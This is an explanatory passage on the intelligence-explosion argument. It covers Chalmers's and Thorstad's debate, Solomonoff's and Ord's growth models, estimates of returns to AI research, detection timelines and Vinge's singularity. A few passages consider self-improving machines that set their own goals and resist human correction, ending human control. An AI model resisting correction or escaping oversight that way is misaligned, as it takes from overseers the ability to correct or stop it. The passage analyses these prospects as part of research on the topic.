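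The chain behaves very differently if the gains shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain followed by gains of 5 and 2.5 per cent. The table continues that pattern and compares it with three others that also start with a 10 per cent gain. The target is 100 times human intelligence, which Chalmers suggested as a possible threshold for AI++.

| Gain from each generation | Intelligence after 5 generations (human = 1) | After 20 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
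|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by a tenth each time (10%, 11%, 12.1%) | 1.8 | 134 | 20 |
| Stays at 10% | 1.6 | 6.7 | 49 |
| Shrinks by a twentieth each time (10%, 9.5%, 9.0%) | 1.5 | 3.5 | Never: levels off at about 7 |
| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | 1.2 | 1.2 | Never: levels off at about 1.2 |

If each gain is half the last, the whole process produces a machine about 21 per cent more intelligent than people. A much milder decline, with each gain 95 per cent as large as the last, also prevents superintelligence on this definition. After five generations, that chain is only slightly behind the one with steady gains, so it would be hard to tell from the early results which one was under way.

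Steady gains are enough for Chalmers's conclusion, and they only have to last for the 49 generations needed to reach the target, in one type of system that people can build. Physics must impose a limit somewhere, but that limit, or diminishing returns, would refute the argument only if it took effect before superintelligence.

The table counts generations but does not show how long each one takes. If each generation takes two years and brings a gain of 10 per cent, 49 generations take 98 years, which is ordinary exponential growth of a little under 5 per cent a year. For progress to accelerate in percentage terms, either the gains must grow or the generations must get shorter.

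Chalmers treated this speeding-up as a "speed explosion", which he wrote is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, although the two work well together. He expected the later steps to be faster because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. This adds a premise about hardware, and it leads to the mathematical models of the loop's speed that began with Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Without that premise, Good's reasoning could lead to superintelligence at a steady pace.

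### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a coherent idea. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he argues that intelligence is unlikely to grow as fast, or for as long, as an intelligence explosion requires. He does not say that an explosion is physically impossible, but he thinks the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided.

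Thorstad's most general objection is that good ideas become harder to find, a point Charles Jones raised about economic growth. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chip manufacturers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, from 1971 to 2014, but this took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the start. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

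Chalmers had anticipated diminishing returns and considered them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an even larger increase in the next generation. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person. The gap between their design abilities seemed small to him, but it was the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance".

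Thorstad has two convincing answers. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue over dozens of generations. The example also depends on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

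Thorstad also criticises Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known. Bostrom suggested that improving machines might get easier as they became more capable. He illustrated this with a machine whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, a rate he compared to Moore's law. But the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, which suggests that improvement was getting harder.

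However, the same figures show why harder ideas need not stop the loop. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling needed roughly 15 per cent more effort than the one before. The chip industry supplied the extra effort by hiring more people and spending more money. In Good's loop, machines would do the research, so doubling computing power could in principle double the number of artificial researchers, much more than the 15 per cent increase needed. Whether progress slows therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the supply of research grows.

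Those additional researchers would be useful only if nothing else held them back, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks matters here. The part of a process that can't be sped up limits the whole, as the day of human decisions did in the ten-day project, but the bottleneck doesn't have to be a person. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

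An editor had already raised a similar objection in a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might resist even very good artificial intelligence for a long time. The editor's example was psychical research, in which many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress over several decades.

Bottlenecks limit the speed of the loop more clearly than they limit how far it can go. A factory that takes two years to build delays the next generation, but it doesn't reduce the improvement. Thorstad's physical constraints, however, could reduce the improvement itself. He notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them. Designers could still look for gains in software or a different kind of hardware, but those gains might be smaller.

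Part of the disagreement is about how fast an explosion has to be. Thorstad objects that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for the explosion most proponents describe. But that pace would easily satisfy Chalmers, who required only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against a takeover of research within days or months.

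### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power increased exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

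This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. Researchers usually compare chess and Go programs by Elo rating, which measures how well one player is expected to score against another. In the standard formula, each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating corresponds to an exponential rise in odds.

Chalmers recognised that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. If every generation multiplies intelligence by 1.1, then on a scale like decibels each generation adds the same 0.4 points, so the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers's answer was to use only measures that fit our ordinary sense of intelligence. But that sense is vague about the difference between a person and a machine 100 times as intelligent, and the argument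 depends on a precise comparison there.

He also offered a version that replaces intelligence with two more specific abilities. One must help create systems with more of that ability, as programming skill might. The other is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and must improve when the first improves enough. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, both abilities will explode.

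This version avoids the dispute over whether general intelligence exists, but it has to assume separately that the two abilities are connected. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but the same may not be true of machines. A system could keep improving at programming without learning to run a laboratory or negotiate a treaty. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle. He suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, but acknowledged that the extent of the correlation was an open question. If the correlation is weak, the explosion could be limited to software.

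### What machine-learning researchers thought

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 about the loop. They asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technical progress more than ten times faster within five years.

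| Response in the 2017 paper | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of them therefore thought the argument unlikely to be right, and fewer than a third thought it likely. The team repeated the question in 2023, in a much larger survey published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Just over half of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance, so opinion had barely changed, even though large language models had transformed the field between the two surveys.

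These answers concern only part of Good's argument. Respondents had to assume that machines can do nearly all the research, which is the hardest thing to achieve. They were also asked about a tenfold speed-up, which would not necessarily produce anything as far beyond people as AI++. Experience in building AI systems doesn't necessarily help researchers judge how a research process will behave when machines run it. The surveys do show that researchers who considered the loop did not find Good's conclusion "unquestionable".

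### Which kinds of independence follow

If Good's argument works, machines can design each generation of machines to be better than the last without human help. Whether they could also do the rest of technical work on their own depends on how closely design ability correlates with other abilities.

The conclusion that machines would direct their own work requires further premises. A brilliant designer can follow someone else's instructions, and Good imagined people giving them. In his 1962 essay, people would let the machines work on the hardest problems in science, and the robots that the machines designed would take orders from people. Machines would take over direction only if they had goals of their own and could act on them, or if people chose to let them decide. Competition might encourage people to do so, because a project that waits for human decisions will fall behind one that doesn't.

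Chalmers considered building AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought this might be a useful first step, but he expected it to be unstable in the long run because someone would eventually build a more autonomous system. He therefore focused on the values people give to the first machines. If people build systems that value scientific progress, those systems will naturally build successors that value it too. People would then set the direction at the beginning and might never be able to revise it.

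People would lose control only if the machines resisted correction, or if events moved too fast for correction to work. Superior intelligence makes this easier to imagine but does not prove that it would happen. Vinge thought it did, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good claimed less in his sentence about the last invention. He wrote that people would no longer *need* to invent anything, and his condition about docility leaves open whether they could still tell the machine to stop.

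## Solomonoff's 1985 model of research that speeds itself up

Good did not say how long each generation of machines would take to design the next. Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, described the process in equations and gave it a timetable. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that machines would join the researchers who make computers cheaper. As computers became cheaper, the same money would buy more machine researchers, who would make computers cheaper still.

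### Buying researchers

Solomonoff expected AI to pass a series of milestones, including a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, a machine that could read almost any English text, and a machine about as good as a person at solving problems in several fields. He thought the general theory was the bottleneck and could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. His equations cover the period after the human-level machine exists, when people can buy copies of it.

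Solomonoff estimated that the price of computing halved about every four years, thanks to a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. He argued that if machines doubled the size of that community, the price would halve in two years.

Let *c* be the size of the community, counting people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let *R* be the yearly spending on machine researchers, and *a* a constant. Then:

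d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *a* at 0.173, which gives the usual four-year halving in cost if the community stays at its original size. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *a*(*c*² − 1)/2. Once *c* is large, the *c*² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, like the balance of the third bank account.

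Any spending at all leads to infinity at a finite date. The amount only changes the date, and not by very much.

| Yearly spending, as a share of what machines equal to the whole human community cost at the start | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.62 |
| 10% | 11.11 |
| 1% | 21.51 |

(Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so the published figures are slightly high.)

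Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of halving in price, they would cost about $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such a result in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he instead estimated hundredfold growth in the community over those 11 years.

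Solomonoff worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Earlier price declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Nordhaus's figures show that computing did keep getting cheaper for several decades. The model also required a program that could do a researcher's job, which was a harder condition to meet, and people disagree about how far current AI systems meet it.

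In this model, people still decide how much to spend on machine researchers and what to do with the results. Solomonoff thought the second decision would be difficult. He compared the output of a community a hundred times larger to a century of advances, from relativity to the digital computer, arriving in a single year. He wanted the machines to explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and thought it would be foolish to use one that nobody could understand.

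### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, retells the model in a simpler form that leaves out the money. Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

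Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, just as infinitely many bounces of the ball fit into two seconds. After the first ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and all the remaining doublings fit into a day and a half.

The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. The history of Moore's law suggests otherwise, because each doubling of transistor counts took roughly 15 per cent more effort than the one before. Researchers who are twice as fast but face 15 per cent more work finish in 57.5 per cent of the time. The series then becomes 2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + …, which adds up to 4.7 years, only slightly more than the original 4.

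The infinity disappears only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last. If it takes exactly twice as much, the extra work cancels out the researchers' extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential.

### The general equation

Most later models replace the story about chips with a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the capability of AI systems, *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

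| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

When *r* is 0.5, AI keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls, and has halved by the end of the second year. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is 1.5, it is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after exactly two years.

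The singularity can be far off even if the exponent is above 1. With these starting values, AI capability becomes infinite after 1/(*r* − 1) years, which is ten years if *r* is 1.1 and a century if *r* is 1.01. When *r* is 1.1, AI has to become about a thousand times as capable before its growth rate doubles.

The value of *r* comes from Charles Jones's equation for research:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β)

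For AI research, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much research work the software does with a given amount of computing, and *L* is the amount of research labour. As before, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve.

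If AI systems do all the research, the labour supply is the amount of computing, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *CA*. (In Kremer's population model, better technology likewise increased the number of inventors.) Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β)

If *C* is fixed, δ*C*^λ is a constant, *k*, and *r* = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Ord's version of Solomonoff's model has λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0, so *r* is 2. If each doubling takes 15 per cent more effort than the last, β is about 0.2 and *r* is about 1.8.

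Because *A* is efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who never become more intelligent. So the best-known equation for an intelligence explosion doesn't model the growth of intelligence, which is what Good's argument was about. Ord regards the equation as a kind of lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

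In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. Suppose instead that the rate of progress is any function of capability, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). A small rise d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up these times gives the length of the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity:

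*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, a singularity occurs at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires *f*(*A*) to stay above zero until then, because otherwise progress would stall before the singularity.

The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* fails the test. Its solution eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Because log *A* grows exponentially, *A* grows double-exponentially, as *A*₀^(*e*^*t*). An AI system that starts at 10 reaches 523 after one year, 24 million after two and about a hundred billion billion after three.

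Growth of this kind could arise if the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A* and each becomes slightly more productive, in proportion to log *A*, by learning from the others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier favoured the same equation for that reason. But only a narrow range of functions produces such growth. Replacing log *A* with its square, or *A* log *A* with *A*^1.01, brings the singularity back.

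A rising growth rate therefore does not show that capability will become infinite. If AI improved at a rate of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, capability would grow as *e*^(0.05*t*²), which never becomes infinite. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether the blow-up condition is met either, because it depends on the whole curve, including levels of capability that nobody has reached.

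The blow-up condition avoids one difficulty with Chalmers's argument, which works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too. The singularity therefore exists on both scales, even though the choice between them affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential.

### Ord's theorem on generation times

All these equations treat progress as continuous. In practice AI improves in steps, because a developer has to design, train and release a system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

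If every generation takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any date, because only finitely many generations fit in before it and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th generation and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. There is a singularity if and only if:

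- the times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a race into infinitely many ever shorter stretches, and the second the boundlessness condition. These examples show that meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other.

| Length of each generation (years) | Gain from each generation | Singularity? |
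|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | Capability doubles | Yes, after 4 years |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 10% each time | No, the times have no finite sum |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | No, the gains level off |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Capability *A* multiplied by 2^*A* | No, the times have no finite sum |
| 1, 1/2^1.01, 1/3^1.01 … | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Yes, after about 100 years |

In the fourth row, a system that starts with a capability of 1 reaches a number 620 digits long after four generations, but there is no singularity. The last row does produce a singularity, even though each generation adds less capability than the one before. Its generations shorten only slightly faster than those in the row above. A singularity therefore depends on how quickly the generations shorten, provided the gains don't shrink too fast.

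Solomonoff's halving is faster than the theorem requires. Ord notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec had found that a quadratic speed-up is enough. If the second generation of machines works 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the times still add up to a finite total. A linear speed-up of 2, 3 and 4 times is too slow for the total to be finite.

The theorem also shows why doubling times, the usual measure of progress in AI, can mislead. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares the capability of the last, from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. The doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8 and then to 0.9, and continues towards zero. Yet no singularity occurs, because the generation time stays at one year. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

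### What keeps generations from getting shorter

Rounds of improvement in AI vary widely in length. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and that designing a better way to train a large model takes months. A system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises its work on a task, in seconds.

The quick loops aren't enough to produce a singularity, because each improves only a small part of the whole system. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out, unless someone also trains a better model. The slow loops include steps that take a minimum amount of time, such as building a factory, running an experiment or training a model. AI systems might speed up training and so shorten the time to the next generation, but Ord expects even that time to reach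 a minimum.

He thinks an explosion might therefore pass through several phases. At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As machines take over the research, generations shorten and growth is faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, provided each generation still gains the same percentage. Finally the gains shrink and capability levels off. The limit might come from what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or from a shortage of training data on some subjects, and it could be far below perfect intelligence.

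Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the equation, so that a discovery speeds up research only after developers have put it to use. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and one set of estimates for λ and β, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, a system at 100 times its starting level would reach 10,000 times that level in six months and 100 million times in a year.

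Most proponents could give up the claim that progress becomes infinite without weakening their case much. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. That could be dangerous even though the growth curve would have the same shape as before.

### Whether the returns are high enough

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Based on preliminary evidence, they think better software alone could cause one, without more or faster chips, and they urge governments to prepare.

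The evidence is mostly estimates of λ/β, which researchers call the returns to software research. (They often write this ratio as *r* too, but it is not the exponent above.) It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, produced two of these estimates in 2025, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision in 2025. The table gives their results as collected in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

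| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

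Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range is entirely above it. All the estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research and developers were also adding computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from larger experiments, which would not be possible in a software-only explosion.

According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a ratio of 1.39. A value of λ above 1 is unusual, because it means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Solomonoff suggested why this might be true of machines in an afterthought to his essay, where he wrote that two experts are better "in the same head" than in the same room, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know.

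With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to 19 months. Chan and colleagues stop after nine doublings, at about 17 months, when progress is roughly ten times as fast as at the start. They treat the point where progress becomes infinite as the point where the model fails.

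### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, objects that these models add up researchers' labour as if quantity could always replace quality. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing on the tasks it can do. He finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

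- If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while people remain the bottleneck on the rest.
- If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same computing power over all of them.

In the ten-day project, an example of the first case, one day of human decisions kept the speedup below tenfold. If AI takes over 60 per cent of that day's work, the limit rises to 25-fold. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, but an explosion is possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. Research can therefore accelerate while still depending partly on people, even to carry it out.

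Tadepalli measures efficiency by how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and compares this with how fast research effort grows. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives the 1.07 in the table.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. He assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's own tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. After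 removing the progress due to extra computing power, he estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

On these figures, efficiency barely passes the threshold and capability passes it easily. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. In another 37 per cent, only capability was fast enough. He warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

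His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the runs. Efficiency is also the quantity researchers know least about. The estimates he combines range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true figure would remove 45 per cent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

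The capability figure may be less secure than it looks, because METR's tasks go up to only about 16 hours of human work and the calculation has to extrapolate to research projects that take months. Ord adds that a time horizon resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR sets, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

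Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest possible obstacles. This omission makes an explosion look easier than it may be. If an AI system had better judgement than any person about which research to pursue, the model would treat it as merely more efficient, which may make an explosion look harder than it is.

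### How late an observer could tell

Early in an explosion, accelerating growth looks much like steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell them apart. In their model, ideas arrive at random intervals, and each improves AI by the same percentage. The average wait between ideas stays the same under steady growth but shortens with each idea in an explosion.

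The idealised observer sees each idea as soon as it arrives and knows the starting pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. She decides once, after a preset number of ideas, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. The table uses the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues and a starting pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Level of AI by then (start = 1) | Months until the decision | Months left before the infinity |
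|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 100,000 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The months are averages. If progress consists of many small ideas, the observer can recognise the explosion with more than half the time still to go, but if it comes in a few large jumps, she has too few intervals to compare until it is nearly over. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because the size of an "idea" has no obvious counterpart in the data. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

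A real observer would have a harder task in most respects. She would see published papers and finished models, often months late, instead of the ideas themselves, and she would have to estimate the starting pace. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that not knowing the pace would by itself raise the number of ideas needed by about 60 per cent. But she might also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as company records of how long each generation took.

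Recognising an explosion also wouldn't reveal its date. Even if the observer knows λ and β exactly, chance makes her forecast of the remaining time as uncertain, in percentage terms, near the end as at the beginning. If she doesn't know them, very late dates are possible, because a ratio only just above 1 delays the infinity almost indefinitely. Li and colleagues tested a spread of ratios matching Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision. Among the cases that exploded, half took less than about 17 months, but 15 per cent took more than five years.

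Anyone planning a response needs to know the current doubling time. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to put in place, and a government wants to be 95 per cent sure of having it ready before the infinity. If ideas are the size of doublings and the returns are those of Chan and colleagues, the government has to start while AI still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The calculation in the table begins at a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late for 95 per cent certainty.

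## Vinge's end of the human era, 1993

Good and Solomonoff wrote about how machines would improve machines. Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, was more concerned with what happens to people once greater-than-human intelligence exists. His version of the singularity depends much more on the arrival of that intelligence than on the shape of any growth curve.

### A problem for novelists

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and published the idea in a column for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

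Vinge cited as evidence the trouble the singularity was giving novelists. He wrote that an author setting a realistic story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still be intelligible. It is easier for an author to invent a faster spaceship than to work out what a far more intelligent character would think of.

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that soon after a machine matched human intelligence, things would be very different and in some sense unknowable, because "the creative impetus would not be from us". This is independence in direction, since something other than people would decide what to invent next.

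Vinge expanded the column into *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In its abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

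- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge also took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so they would probably fail together if hardware stopped improving.

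Vinge based his forecast largely on decades of steady improvement in hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 whose participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. Most expected hardware to match it in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a thousandfold gap would take 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold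 gap 50 years, so the disagreement about neurons could by itself move the date from 2007 to 2042.

The fastest supercomputers are now more than ten million times as fast as those of 1993 on the standard test. They passed the brain long ago by the first minority's estimate, but are still a few hundred times too slow to match it by the second's.

Vinge thought self-aware machines would require more than powerful hardware. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought such machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than human brains. He had no trend from which to estimate how long the software would delay them.

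Vinge's window has a little over four years left. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) was waiting for a system that surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI systems now outperform people at many tasks, but no developer has shown that a system meets that standard.

### Why faster minds would speed up progress

Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that progress would be fast. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. People can run "what if" simulations in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way.

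Suppose a poisonous berry spreads to an island. Over many generations, the island's birds will come to avoid it, because birds that dislike the taste leave more offspring. A person who sees one sick bird can imagine what would happen if they ate the berry and leave it alone. A fast enough computer might predict the effects of a million kinds of berries from their chemistry before anyone had picked one.

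Simulation could also speed up the design of better minds, so Vinge saw no reason why superhuman minds wouldn't create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would have been "just tweaking some parameters". He then asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after that.

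Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", but he had no particular equation in mind. In a lecture to programmers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that nothing necessarily becomes infinite at a singularity. He had chosen the word to mean a place where the rules change and what follows is harder to predict than earlier advances were.

In *Singularity*, Robin Hanson (1998) thought the speed of the change was the most radical part of Vinge's claim. Most thoughtful people would accept, he wrote, that our descendants might become almost unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took the evolutionary argument to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and found that history didn't fit. Progress accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed,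 but hardly accelerated during the twentieth century, when computers became enormously faster.

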